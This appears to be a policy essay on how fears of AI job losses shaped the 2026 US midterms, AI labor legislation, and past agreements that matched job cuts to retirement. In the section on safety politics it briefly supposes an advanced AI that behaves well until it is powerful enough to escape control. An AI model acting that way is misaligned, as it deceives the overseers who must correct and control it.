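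These are observers' impressions, and a voter can resent both her electricity bill and AI. A better test would be to check whether people who feared for their jobs were more likely than their neighbors to vote against a data center.

### What people say about jobs when asked

Job fears are much more common when pollsters ask about them directly. In a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters reported by The New Republic, 73 percent were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States. Sixty-two percent worried that it could affect their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them.

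In a poll commissioned by the advocacy group Working Families Power, at least 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to support retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. Large majorities also wanted employers to give notice before replacing jobs and to pay taxes toward the programs. Some of the poll's statements were easy to agree with, such as that AI should "work for working people".

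Younger people seem more worried than older ones. Cameron cites an October report from TIAA, a retirement-savings company, in which 40 percent of people surveyed called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. The figure was 51 percent among members of Generation Z, who are in their twenties or younger. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years training and going into debt, only for AI to eliminate the work.

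People are also uneasy about the pace of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent did not think building data centers rapidly was a good thing. That question was about construction, so it is weak evidence of how fast people would accept changes to their own work.

### How much AI moved votes

Pollsters differed widely on how much AI and data centers affected the election, mostly because they asked different questions. The table combines figures from Lundry, Mills and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

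| Poll | Question | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centers crucial? | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? ("a lot" or "some") | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote at all? | 33% |
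| NBC poll before the election | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
| TrueDot | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% |
| Cygnal (Buchanan's firm) | What drove your vote? | 1% |

TrueDot split its sample of voters at random, so wording alone accounts for the gap between 57 and 33 percent. Many people will say an issue mattered at least a little if a pollster asks how much it mattered, but fewer will if they can first say that it didn't matter.

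Questions that ask for the single most important issue can understate the influence of AI and data centers. Someone who is angry about a data center because of her electricity bill may choose the cost of living. AI and data centers probably influenced a large minority of voters, perhaps a third, and were the main reason for very few. By comparison, 89 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and 90 percent said the same of government corruption.

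*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

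But other evidence suggests that the issue gave Democrats only a modest advantage. Trump was unpopular for many reasons, and his party would probably have lost seats anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. They may have been running in harder districts, or, as Reason suggests, their opponents may have turned against data centers too, leaving voters little choice on the issue.

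The governors' races show how hard it is to separate these effects. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more critical of data centers before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

In Pennsylvania, the Democratic congressional candidate Paige Cognetti connected AI to earlier job losses in an advertisement recalling the big companies that had once "left us with their mess to clean up", according to *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026). The advertisement gave a familiar explanation to towns hurt by the decline of older industries, blaming AI companies as foreign competitors had been blamed in 2016.

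### What AI-funded committees spent

The AI industry also spent money to influence the election, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, the largest network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, favors more regulation.

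White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, put combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million. Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million of that, leaving roughly $80 million for AI.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed campaign finance records and race ratings. According to a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks of AI committees spent $50.7 million in party primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress, and told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to the issue of AI.

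The committees were more cautious in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

AI super PACs often lost the races they did enter. Their biggest general-election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). An early count showed that the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of twelve competitive races (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

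These defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing AI companies. Most of the money in White's count came from crypto, and a committee that backs Republicans in a good year for Democrats will lose many races whatever it stands for. The results may still make legislators less afraid of the industry's money, which could affect future laws more than the outcome of any one race.

### Whether AI will dominate the 2028 election

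McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He concedes that this will sound absurd to most Americans, and that AI does not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the country's most important problems. He bases the prediction on how quickly the leading models are improving. Their capabilities have been doubling about every four months since 2024, a pace that would make the best models 250 times as capable by the election. He expects voters to react once AI starts to affect their own lives through lost jobs, surveillance or security threats.

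Public opinion can change within a year or two. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans supported building data centers and 42 percent opposed it, according to a Heatmap poll that Brookings cites. A year later, candidates in both parties were running advertisements against them. Part of the apparent shift in opinion comes from poll wording, since later polls often asked about a data center nearby. Even so, data centers were barely an issue in the 2024 election, and two years later they influenced perhaps a third of voters.

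Job losses may lag behind improvements in AI. If displacement grows only after 2027, as Goldman Sachs expects, voters in November 2028 will have seen less than a year of that growth.

The number of people laid off because of AI could also still be small by the 2028 election. If the job cuts that employers attribute to AI kept growing at their 2026 pace for two more years, they would total about 1.5 million since 2023, or 0.9 percent of the labor force. This total leaves out young people whom employers never hired, and a recession could raise it quickly. But unless layoffs grow even faster, most voters who worry about AI and jobs in 2028 will still have jobs. Kurer's research on routine workers suggests that such voters can nonetheless change an election.

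Rapid job losses might not put AI at the top of polls on the country's biggest problem either. A laid-off accountant may answer "jobs" or "the economy," just as voters worried about electricity bills chose the cost of living in 2026. AI could therefore decide many votes while still ranking low in them.

AI could also rank high among voters' concerns without helping either party. If Democrats and Republicans both promise to restrain AI companies, worried voters will have to choose on other grounds. The parties could still compete over what to do for people who lose their jobs, but neither has worked out an answer yet. Mamo, when asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs. He admitted that the rules would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell when automation has caused a layoff.

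## How job fears shape AI law

American politicians have written many bills about AI and jobs and passed few of them. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, counts six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. These dealt mainly with collecting data and training workers.

Later bills were more ambitious, proposing longer unemployment benefits, a tax on technology companies, public ownership of AI firms or a halt to new data centers. None had become law by early December 2026. In August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of selected bills kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images posted online without consent.

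| Aim | Proposal | How it works | Main sponsors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs | Senators Warner (Democrat) and Hawley (Republican) | In committee |
| Measure | California SB 951 | Layoff notices must say if AI is responsible | State senator Reyes (Democrat) | Signed, takes effect July 2027 |
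| Compensate | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Longer and broader unemployment benefits | Senator Wyden (Democrat) | Introduced in October |
| Compensate | Make AI Work for Americans Act | A tax on big technology companies pays for training and a safety net | Senator Kelly (Democrat) | Introduced by September |
| Share gains | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | A one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock | Senator Sanders (independent) | Announced in June |
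| Restrict | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new data centers until Congress regulates them | Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Not passed, but gaining House Democrats' support |
| Restrict | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Representative Casar (Democrat) | In committee since September |

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide what comes to a vote, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

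### Counting the jobs AI takes

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger American employers to warn workers before a mass layoff. Several states have their own versions, and three have added provisions on AI, starting with New York in 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer in New York filed a notice citing AI over the next year.

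New York is only one state, and its notices cover only larger layoffs, but a count of zero is hard to reconcile with the more than 140,000 job cuts that U.S. employers publicly blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Executives who cite AI to please investors gain nothing by putting it on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

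Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951 also requires the state to publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter, so voters should have several before the November 2028 presidential election. If California employers answer as New York's did, the official count will be close to zero, and politicians who doubt that AI is eliminating jobs will be able to cite it.

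Layoff notices also miss most of the displacement seen so far, because employers don't file them for graduates they never hired. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to help fill this gap by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

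The federal Clarity Act would also cover more than layoffs. It would show which jobs companies eliminate, which workers they retrain and where new work appears, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Its supporters disagree about what the numbers will show. Hawley has said that experts expect unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, while Representative Sara Jacobs, who backs the House version, says nobody yet knows when or how much AI will affect work. Both can vote to count the losses, which may be why measurement bills attract both parties.

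The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) went to the health, education, labor and pensions committee, according to its official record. Sanders is about to become that committee's chair, so a new version could at least get a hearing in 2027.

GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Suppose an insurer buys software that drafts claims letters, loses a large customer the same spring, and lays off 60 clerks that summer. The company may not know how many of them it would have kept without the software. Any number it reports will be partly a guess, and it will know that politicians are watching.

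### Paying the people who lose work

Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, which now varies by state, and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the usual maximum of 26, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Wyden described the bill as preparation for job losses that have not yet happened on a large scale.

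AI could do great harm to particular occupations without triggering those 52 weeks. The national unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, and raising it to 8.5 percent would take about 7.6 million more unemployed people. If the million-worker occupation lost half its jobs in two years and none of those 500,000 people found work, the rate would rise by only 0.3 points. The trigger suits a recession or very broad layoffs. A bookkeeper who loses her job while the rest of the economy is growing would have to rely on the bill's other provisions.

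Sen. Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would put money from its tax into an "AI Horizon Fund." *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, quotes Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as saying the bill's policies would help workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career." Most American proposals help only people who have already lost a job. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centers. Such taxes might pay for retraining even if they did not slow automation.

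Training is the most common remedy proposed in Congress, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in June that the Trump administration had cut programs that give workers new skills. GovAI asks whether pilots and grants could grow fast enough if many workers lost their jobs quickly. Moving several hundred thousand clerks into new work within two years would require courses and teachers already in place.

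German law avoids the problem of proving that AI caused a layoff, because its rules apply whether the cause is software or a lost contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees can elect a works council. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must consult the council before large layoffs or the introduction of fundamentally new ways of working. The council cannot veto the change, but it can usually force the company to agree to a "social plan" that compensates people who lose out. Like American unemployment insurance, these rules do not help young people whom the company never hired.

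### Owning a share of the companies

Both Sanders and Trump have shown interest in public ownership of AI companies. Garekar (2026) reported in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that Trump was preparing in June 2026 to host the heads of leading AI firms to discuss government equity stakes. Sanders announced his one-time tax on AI companies' stock the same month. He has argued that humanity's collective knowledge made AI possible, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone.

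Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders wants to use the government's stake to pay Americans $1,000 a year. Paying all of the roughly 340 million people in the country would cost $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion to cover that, so a half share would be enough only if the taxed companies were worth about $17 trillion together.

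The payment would replace only 2 percent of the salary of a worker who lost a $50,000 job, whereas the typical worker in Jacobs's survey wanted 70 to 80 percent to leave a job willingly. Paying everyone the same amount spreads the gains from AI but does little for the people who lose jobs in mid-career.

A government that held half of an AI company's shares would also lose money whenever it slowed the company down, which would give it a reason not to restrict AI. Voters who received a yearly check might see a limit on AI as a cut in their income. A sovereign fund could therefore make later restrictions harder to pass, although Sanders wants both the fund and restrictions.

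### Stopping construction

The moratorium bill would halt new data centers nationwide until Congress adopted comprehensive rules. It had little support in July 2026, when *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was about to vote on data centers but was not considering a moratorium.

In the November ballot measures, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere. Two weeks later, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone has joined them. As the most senior Democrat on the energy committee, he would normally become its chair in January.

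Supporters argued for it mainly on grounds other than jobs. The environmental group Food & Water Watch asks supporters to send Congress a letter that covers electricity bills, water, pollution and the climate but does not mention employment (Food & Water Watch, *Congress*, campaign page).

A halt to data center construction would affect jobs only indirectly, because companies could still replace workers with AI run in existing data centers. If demand for AI kept growing while the supply of computing power did not, the price of using AI would rise, and some firms might put off automating or pay for computing abroad.

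Demands for direct limits on replacing workers have come mainly from unions. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. National Nurses United insists that hospitals get union approval before introducing technology that affects patient care. Garekar also describes an arbitration case in which journalists forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May, after the tools produced faulty reports without an editor's review. That victory rested on a contract and concerned the quality of the work, so it may not help workers whose jobs AI does well.

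### What pulls the other way

Competition with China is an argument against any measure that would slow American AI. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) contrasts the senators' concern with the Trump administration's view that AI is key to American competitiveness. The argument is weak against reporting rules or unemployment benefits, which don't slow AI development, but much stronger against a national moratorium, because Chinese companies could keep building.

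Investment is another reason for caution, because building data centers creates work for electricians and builders even if the finished buildings employ few people. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects Republicans to argue that the country is losing some office work but gaining blue-collar jobs, which fits the party's support for tariffs and manufacturing. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are young, urban and more likely to vote Democratic, so the losses would do Republicans less political harm.

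The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. So far, every American law that makes employers report AI layoffs is a state law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's campaign against each such attempt. The group argues that only Congress could override state laws.

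In June 2026, two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labor unions and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Layoff-notice laws might have survived the freeze because they bind employers, not AI developers, but unions had other state rules to protect.

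Industry money has a similar effect. Garekar notes that technology companies remain major political donors, while unions represent only a small part of the office workforce now at risk. AI job losses are also scattered, unlike the factory closures that devastated particular towns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that a British AI bill has stalled and that the European Union has slimmed down its AI Act because the industry "turns up organised at every stage" and the public does not. The European act sets rules for AI that employers use to hire, promote or fire people, but it does not limit how many people they may replace.

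### Whether anger over jobs can carry safety rules

People who worry that advanced AI could escape human control have long lacked voter support, and some hope job losses will provide it. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *Automation and its Discontents*. They want an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced AI, and they doubt accidents will persuade the public to support one. A small accident looks like a fault engineers can fix, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to.

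Some argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. It would mobilize unions, which can organize across borders, and business owners with something to lose. These groups might demand that governments freeze AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs. A freeze would also protect humanity from more dangerous systems, even if most of its supporters had never thought about that danger.

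Their argument depends on how fast workers are displaced. If it happens gradually, new kinds of work appear and governments can calm people with small concessions. Workers who lose out one at a time may blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date. Only a fast shock would make them see a common cause. This fits the difference between attrition and mass layoffs. However, European farmers organized during a slow decline because they already had strong unions.

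Sterri and Skjelbred accept that if workers must "feel the pain" before they act, people who want a ban have a reason to let automation speed up and to oppose measures that soften it. By that reasoning, Wyden's benefits and Kelly's retraining fund would be obstacles to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred call these strategies for winning a ban "ethically dubious" but defend them as less bad than hoping for accidents, since society generally accepts that automation harms some people for everyone's long-run benefit.

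Sterri and Skjelbred also list the dangers of their plan. Unemployment among educated people could increase the number of people able and willing to misuse AI. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree. And a movement that had helped to speed up layoffs would have little credibility with the people laid off. They suggest dividing the work between those who accelerate automation and those who build the coalition, and admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became known.

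Most people on this side of the dispute expect anger over jobs whatever they do, and they want to direct it, not speed anything up. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum essay, treats job loss as the event most likely to mobilize the public but warns that AI safety may become a left-versus-right issue. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults AI safety advocates for raising the alarm before they had a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety into political action.

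Leicht thinks it is a mistake to count on job losses to bring about strong AI regulation. Voters who are angry about jobs want action on jobs, and parties can offer that without regulating AI models. He expects Democrats to turn against AI and Republicans, who have tied themselves to the industry, to defend it. Democrats would then need measures to offer, but he notes that few measures against AI protect employment.

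The local votes on data centers support his side. Banning a data center from one town does almost nothing to protect local jobs, and the developer can train the same model in another state. Safety advocates gain little from such a ban except evidence that voters are willing to restrain the industry.

A national moratorium is a harder case because training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power. A long halt could slow their development in the United States, as many safety advocates want, but it could equally push construction abroad, beyond the reach of American rules. The bill's supporters have not designed it around the dangers of particular models.

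Sanders is now trying to turn anger over job losses into anger over AI's threat to human survival. When he declared AI a national emergency in the Senate on December 2, 2026, he spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs," but his main subject was human survival. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes this as a playbook for the 2028 campaign. His bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards exist, according to *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

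*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders cited the data-center votes in the speech as an "unmistakable message" to Congress. But those voters worried more about electricity bills than about AI. Giella also cites a Politico poll that supports Sanders better, in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Those people may support safety rules without worrying about jobs, but very few voters in 2026 called AI their most important issue.

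Unions rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft, and a safety group also objected to it for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and safety advocates would find it harder to write a bill together than to oppose one. A union would probably ask for limits on layoffs, while a safety group might ask for limits on what developers may train, and each could get what it wanted without helping the other.

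### What the frontier laws cover

The main state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) deal with safety rather than jobs, and they passed without help from a jobs movement. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

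California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out job losses. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model led employers to lay off 200,000 people, those workers would lose far more than $1 billion in wages, but lost wages are not property damage and the layoffs would not be a single incident.

Connecticut comes closest to combining the two concerns. Its 2026 AI act requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring, and it also covers layoff notices. But these rules apply to employers and don't depend on how powerful a model is.

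So safety advocates have been able to pass disclosure rules for developers without the votes of angry workers. A ban or a long pause would cost the industry far more and need much broader support, so the case for an alliance with workers is strongest for those measures, though Sanders's proposed ban has not left committee.

### The companies' own limits

In November 2026 AI companies began to propose limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

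On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that the wish to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They added that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, a concern that also weighs against a moratorium.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. He thinks perplexity alone would make a poor limit because it ignores the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Companies could game it or put more effort into that stage.

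These proposals are based on concerns about safety and human control, and the conditions for passing a limit concern how well developers understand their models. A developer could meet all of these conditions while its customers laid off half their clerks. According to the forum essay on extinction risk, Anthropic has elsewhere argued for an option to slow or pause AI so that society, as well as safety research, can keep up. That reasoning could include jobs, but a limit based on perplexity would not measure job losses.

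The proposals are also voluntary, so they need no votes in Congress. Companies could adopt them without settling who pays for retraining or whether layoffs must stop, which are the questions workers have put to politicians.

A cap on AI capability would affect employment mainly in the longer run. If developers agreed to release nothing better than today's models, an insurer could still automate its claims office with software it can already buy. The cap might protect jobs that today's models can't do but future ones could. If Catrinescu is right that better AI will let juniors take over senior work in the 2030s, many of those jobs belong to people in mid-career.

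## Slowing deployment to the pace of retirement

Some agreements between employers, unions and governments have protected mid-career workers without holding back technology. They let firms change how the work was done, ruled out layoffs of current workers, and relied on attrition to shrink the workforce. Longshoremen on the US Pacific coast reached one in 1960, and German coal miners did so in 2007.

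### Selling the work rules on the Pacific docks

In the 1950s, longshoremen loaded most cargo by hand, and the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) controlled how they did it. The union had won power over hiring after a long strike in 1934. No sling could carry more than 2,100 pounds, and crews of eight were normal even where four would have been enough. Carlsson writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that four men often played cards while the other four worked. Meanwhile, trucks were taking coastal cargo away from ships, and the union's president, Harry Bridges, decided that the union could not block machines forever.

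ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) let employers bring in labor-saving equipment, shrink crews and stop hiring unnecessary men, as long as the work stayed safe and did not become too hard for any individual. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for longshoremen and clerks, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million.

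The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) summarizes how the union and the employers explained the deal. Three-fifths of the yearly payment was the men's "share of the machine," and the rest was the price of the work rules they had given up. The agreement had several defenses against a fall in work:

- Employers could not lay off any fully registered man. The parties had stopped registering new men in 1958, and expected deaths and retirements to remove about 4 percent of the workforce each year.
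- Regular longshoremen would take over work from casual ones.
- A man could retire at 62 on $220 a month, which fell to $115 at 65, when Social Security began. If he kept working until normal retirement, he received the extra money as a lump sum of $7,920.
- If work fell sharply, the parties could make early retirement compulsory, at $320 a month.
- If average earnings still fell below 35 hours' basic pay a week because of the new methods, the fund would make up the difference.

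The cost to employers was modest. Shipping lines paid a charge on each ton of cargo, according to Kagan's study of American and Dutch ports, *How much does law matter?* (1989). The West Coast had 16,002 registered workers in 1960 (Air Freight News, 2023), so the fund received about $310 a year for each of them, or roughly 5 percent of a year's basic pay. Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, about seven times what employers had paid into the fund.

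### What happened when the containers came

The early years hardly tested the promise, because trade was growing. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) shows that longshoremen worked 23.8 million hours in 1960 and 26.7 million in 1966. The fund had $13 million left over, and the union used most of it to pay each full-time longshoreman $1,200. The 1966 renewal raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee of weekly pay.

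Shipping containers then spread quickly. Hours fell from 24.3 million in 1969 to 12.1 million in 1975, or about 11 percent a year, almost three times the attrition rate the parties had counted on. The ILWU struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers. The settlement, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and partly registered men 18 hours. It capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each of the 15,000 strikers. The 1973 contract then barred any cut in the registered workforce except through normal attrition.

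By Kagan's count, the registered workforce shrank from 13,150 in 1972 to 10,187 in 1982, or about 2.5 percent a year, the same as the retirement rate in the million-worker example. Jobs therefore disappeared at roughly the pace of retirement even though the work had disappeared much faster, and employers paid some men for hours when there was nothing to unload.

Employers could afford this because each man moved so much more cargo that labor costs fell from $3.35 per ton in 1960 to $2.50 in 1980, before adjusting for inflation. The men also did well. Their basic hourly pay rose from almost 25 percent above the manufacturing average in 1960 to 77 percent above it in 1986.

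Between 1972 and 1982, the number of longshoremen fell by 59 percent on the East and Gulf coasts and by 23 percent on the West Coast. The agreement explains only part of this difference, because Pacific ports also gained most from growing trade with Asia and would probably have kept more of their workers under any contract.

### The men outside the agreement

Only men who were fully registered in 1960 could draw on the fund. Partly registered "B men" took the jobs that full members didn't want, and casual workers, hired by the day, ranked below them. In *B Men and Automation*, Weir (1967) complained that B men, casuals and younger members moved much of the cargo that paid for older men's bonuses but received none of the money. Weir was a fierce critic of Bridges, but the exclusions are in the agreement's text.

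B men paid union dues but had no vote. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them from the docks after secret proceedings. Many were young and Black, and they fought a 17-year legal battle, according to the historian Lim.

Even full members were divided. More than a third voted against the 1960 agreement, and 42 percent opposed its renewal in 1966. The renewal lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but won in San Francisco, where retired members could vote. Some objected to heavier work. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions that an earlier one had handed down.

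### Ending German coal mining without layoffs

The German government, the coal company and the union chose an end date for coal mining by working out how fast miners could leave. This makes the case a useful comparison for AI, although German mining declined because imported coal was cheaper rather than because of a new machine.

Germany's hard coal industry once employed more than 600,000 people, according to *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (2019). In 1968 most of what remained in the Ruhr merged into one company, later called RAG, which had 184,500 workers. It then shrank for decades without compulsory layoffs. Bernd Tönjes, the head of its mining business, told parliament in 2007 that the workforce had fallen by more than 50,000 since 1997 and would be about 30,000 at the end of the year (*Stellungnahme von Bernd Tönjes*). The workforce therefore shrank by about 9 percent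 a year, nearly four times as fast as normal retirement in the million-worker example. The company managed this with early retirement, transfers and help in finding other work.

In February 2007 the federal government, the two coal-mining states, RAG and the miners' union, IG BCE, agreed to end subsidized mining by the end of 2018. RAG had modeled end dates from 2012 to 2020 and concluded that 2018 was the earliest that would avoid compulsory layoffs. In its model, RAG based each year's output entirely on how many miners would remain.

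The closing date mattered because of the early-retirement rules in the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung der Beendigung des subventionierten Steinkohlenbergbaus zum Jahr 2018* (2007), the law that financed the closure. Underground miners who lost their jobs at 50 or older, and surface workers at 57 or older, could receive an allowance for up to five years until their miners' pension began. An underground miner who was 39 at the end of 2007 would turn 50 by the time the last mine closed. If mining had ended in 2012, he would have had to be 45 at the end of 2007 to qualify. Each additional year of mining allowed another year's cohort to reach the qualifying age.

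Some politicians wanted a faster exit. Schmitt (2007), an energy economist who gave evidence to parliament, quoted a proposal according to which a socially acceptable exit was possible by 2012. RAG had an obvious interest in a later date, but a federal agency checked the data in RAG's model.

Taxpayers covered most of the cost. The law allowed federal spending of up to €13.9 billion between 2009 and 2019 on coal sales and mine closures. Flach, Claus and colleagues (2007), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, put the federal share of the early-retirement allowance at about €1.4 billion, a tenth as much. Pensioning off miners cost much less than keeping loss-making mines open until the miners were old enough to qualify. A World Bank report posted by the Transparency Partnership estimates that the phase-out cost €38 billion from 2006 to 2018. That is more than €1 million for each person employed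 at the end of 2007, though the total includes the cost of closing mines.

The miners contributed too, giving up wage increases and sharing shifts to avoid layoffs, according to WRI's *Germany*. Their union, IG BCE, told parliament that ending coal mining was a mistake but accepted that politicians had the right to decide, as long as nobody was laid off.

The promise did not protect every mine worker. The Düsseldorf regional labor court's press release *Kündigung eines Bergmanns aus dem Bereich Übertage* describes a surface worker who had been at one mine since 1995. The company moved him to a unit that cleared up after the closures, then shut the unit and dismissed him at the end of 2021. He settled for €55,000.

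Young people lost their route into the industry because RAG planned for no new hires and far fewer apprenticeships. The company also urged its younger miners to look for careers elsewhere. In mining cities such as Gelsenkirchen and Herne, unemployment averaged 16 percent, compared with 8.8 percent nationally.

According to the World Bank report, Germany's mining regions fared better than Britain's, where closures were faster and less planned. The Netherlands closed its mines in about ten years without high costs or severe lasting harm, so a well-planned transition may not need to be very long.

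### Recent contracts on automation and AI

West Coast port employers made a similar bargain in 2002, this time over office work. Scanners, cameras and satellite positioning were going to eliminate the jobs of 400 to 600 clerks who checked trucks and planned where containers went. These jobs resembled many of those now exposed to AI. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* reports that the clerks were guaranteed work on the docks until they retired. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* describes the guarantee as covering all unionized dockworkers, whose numbers would fall as they retired.

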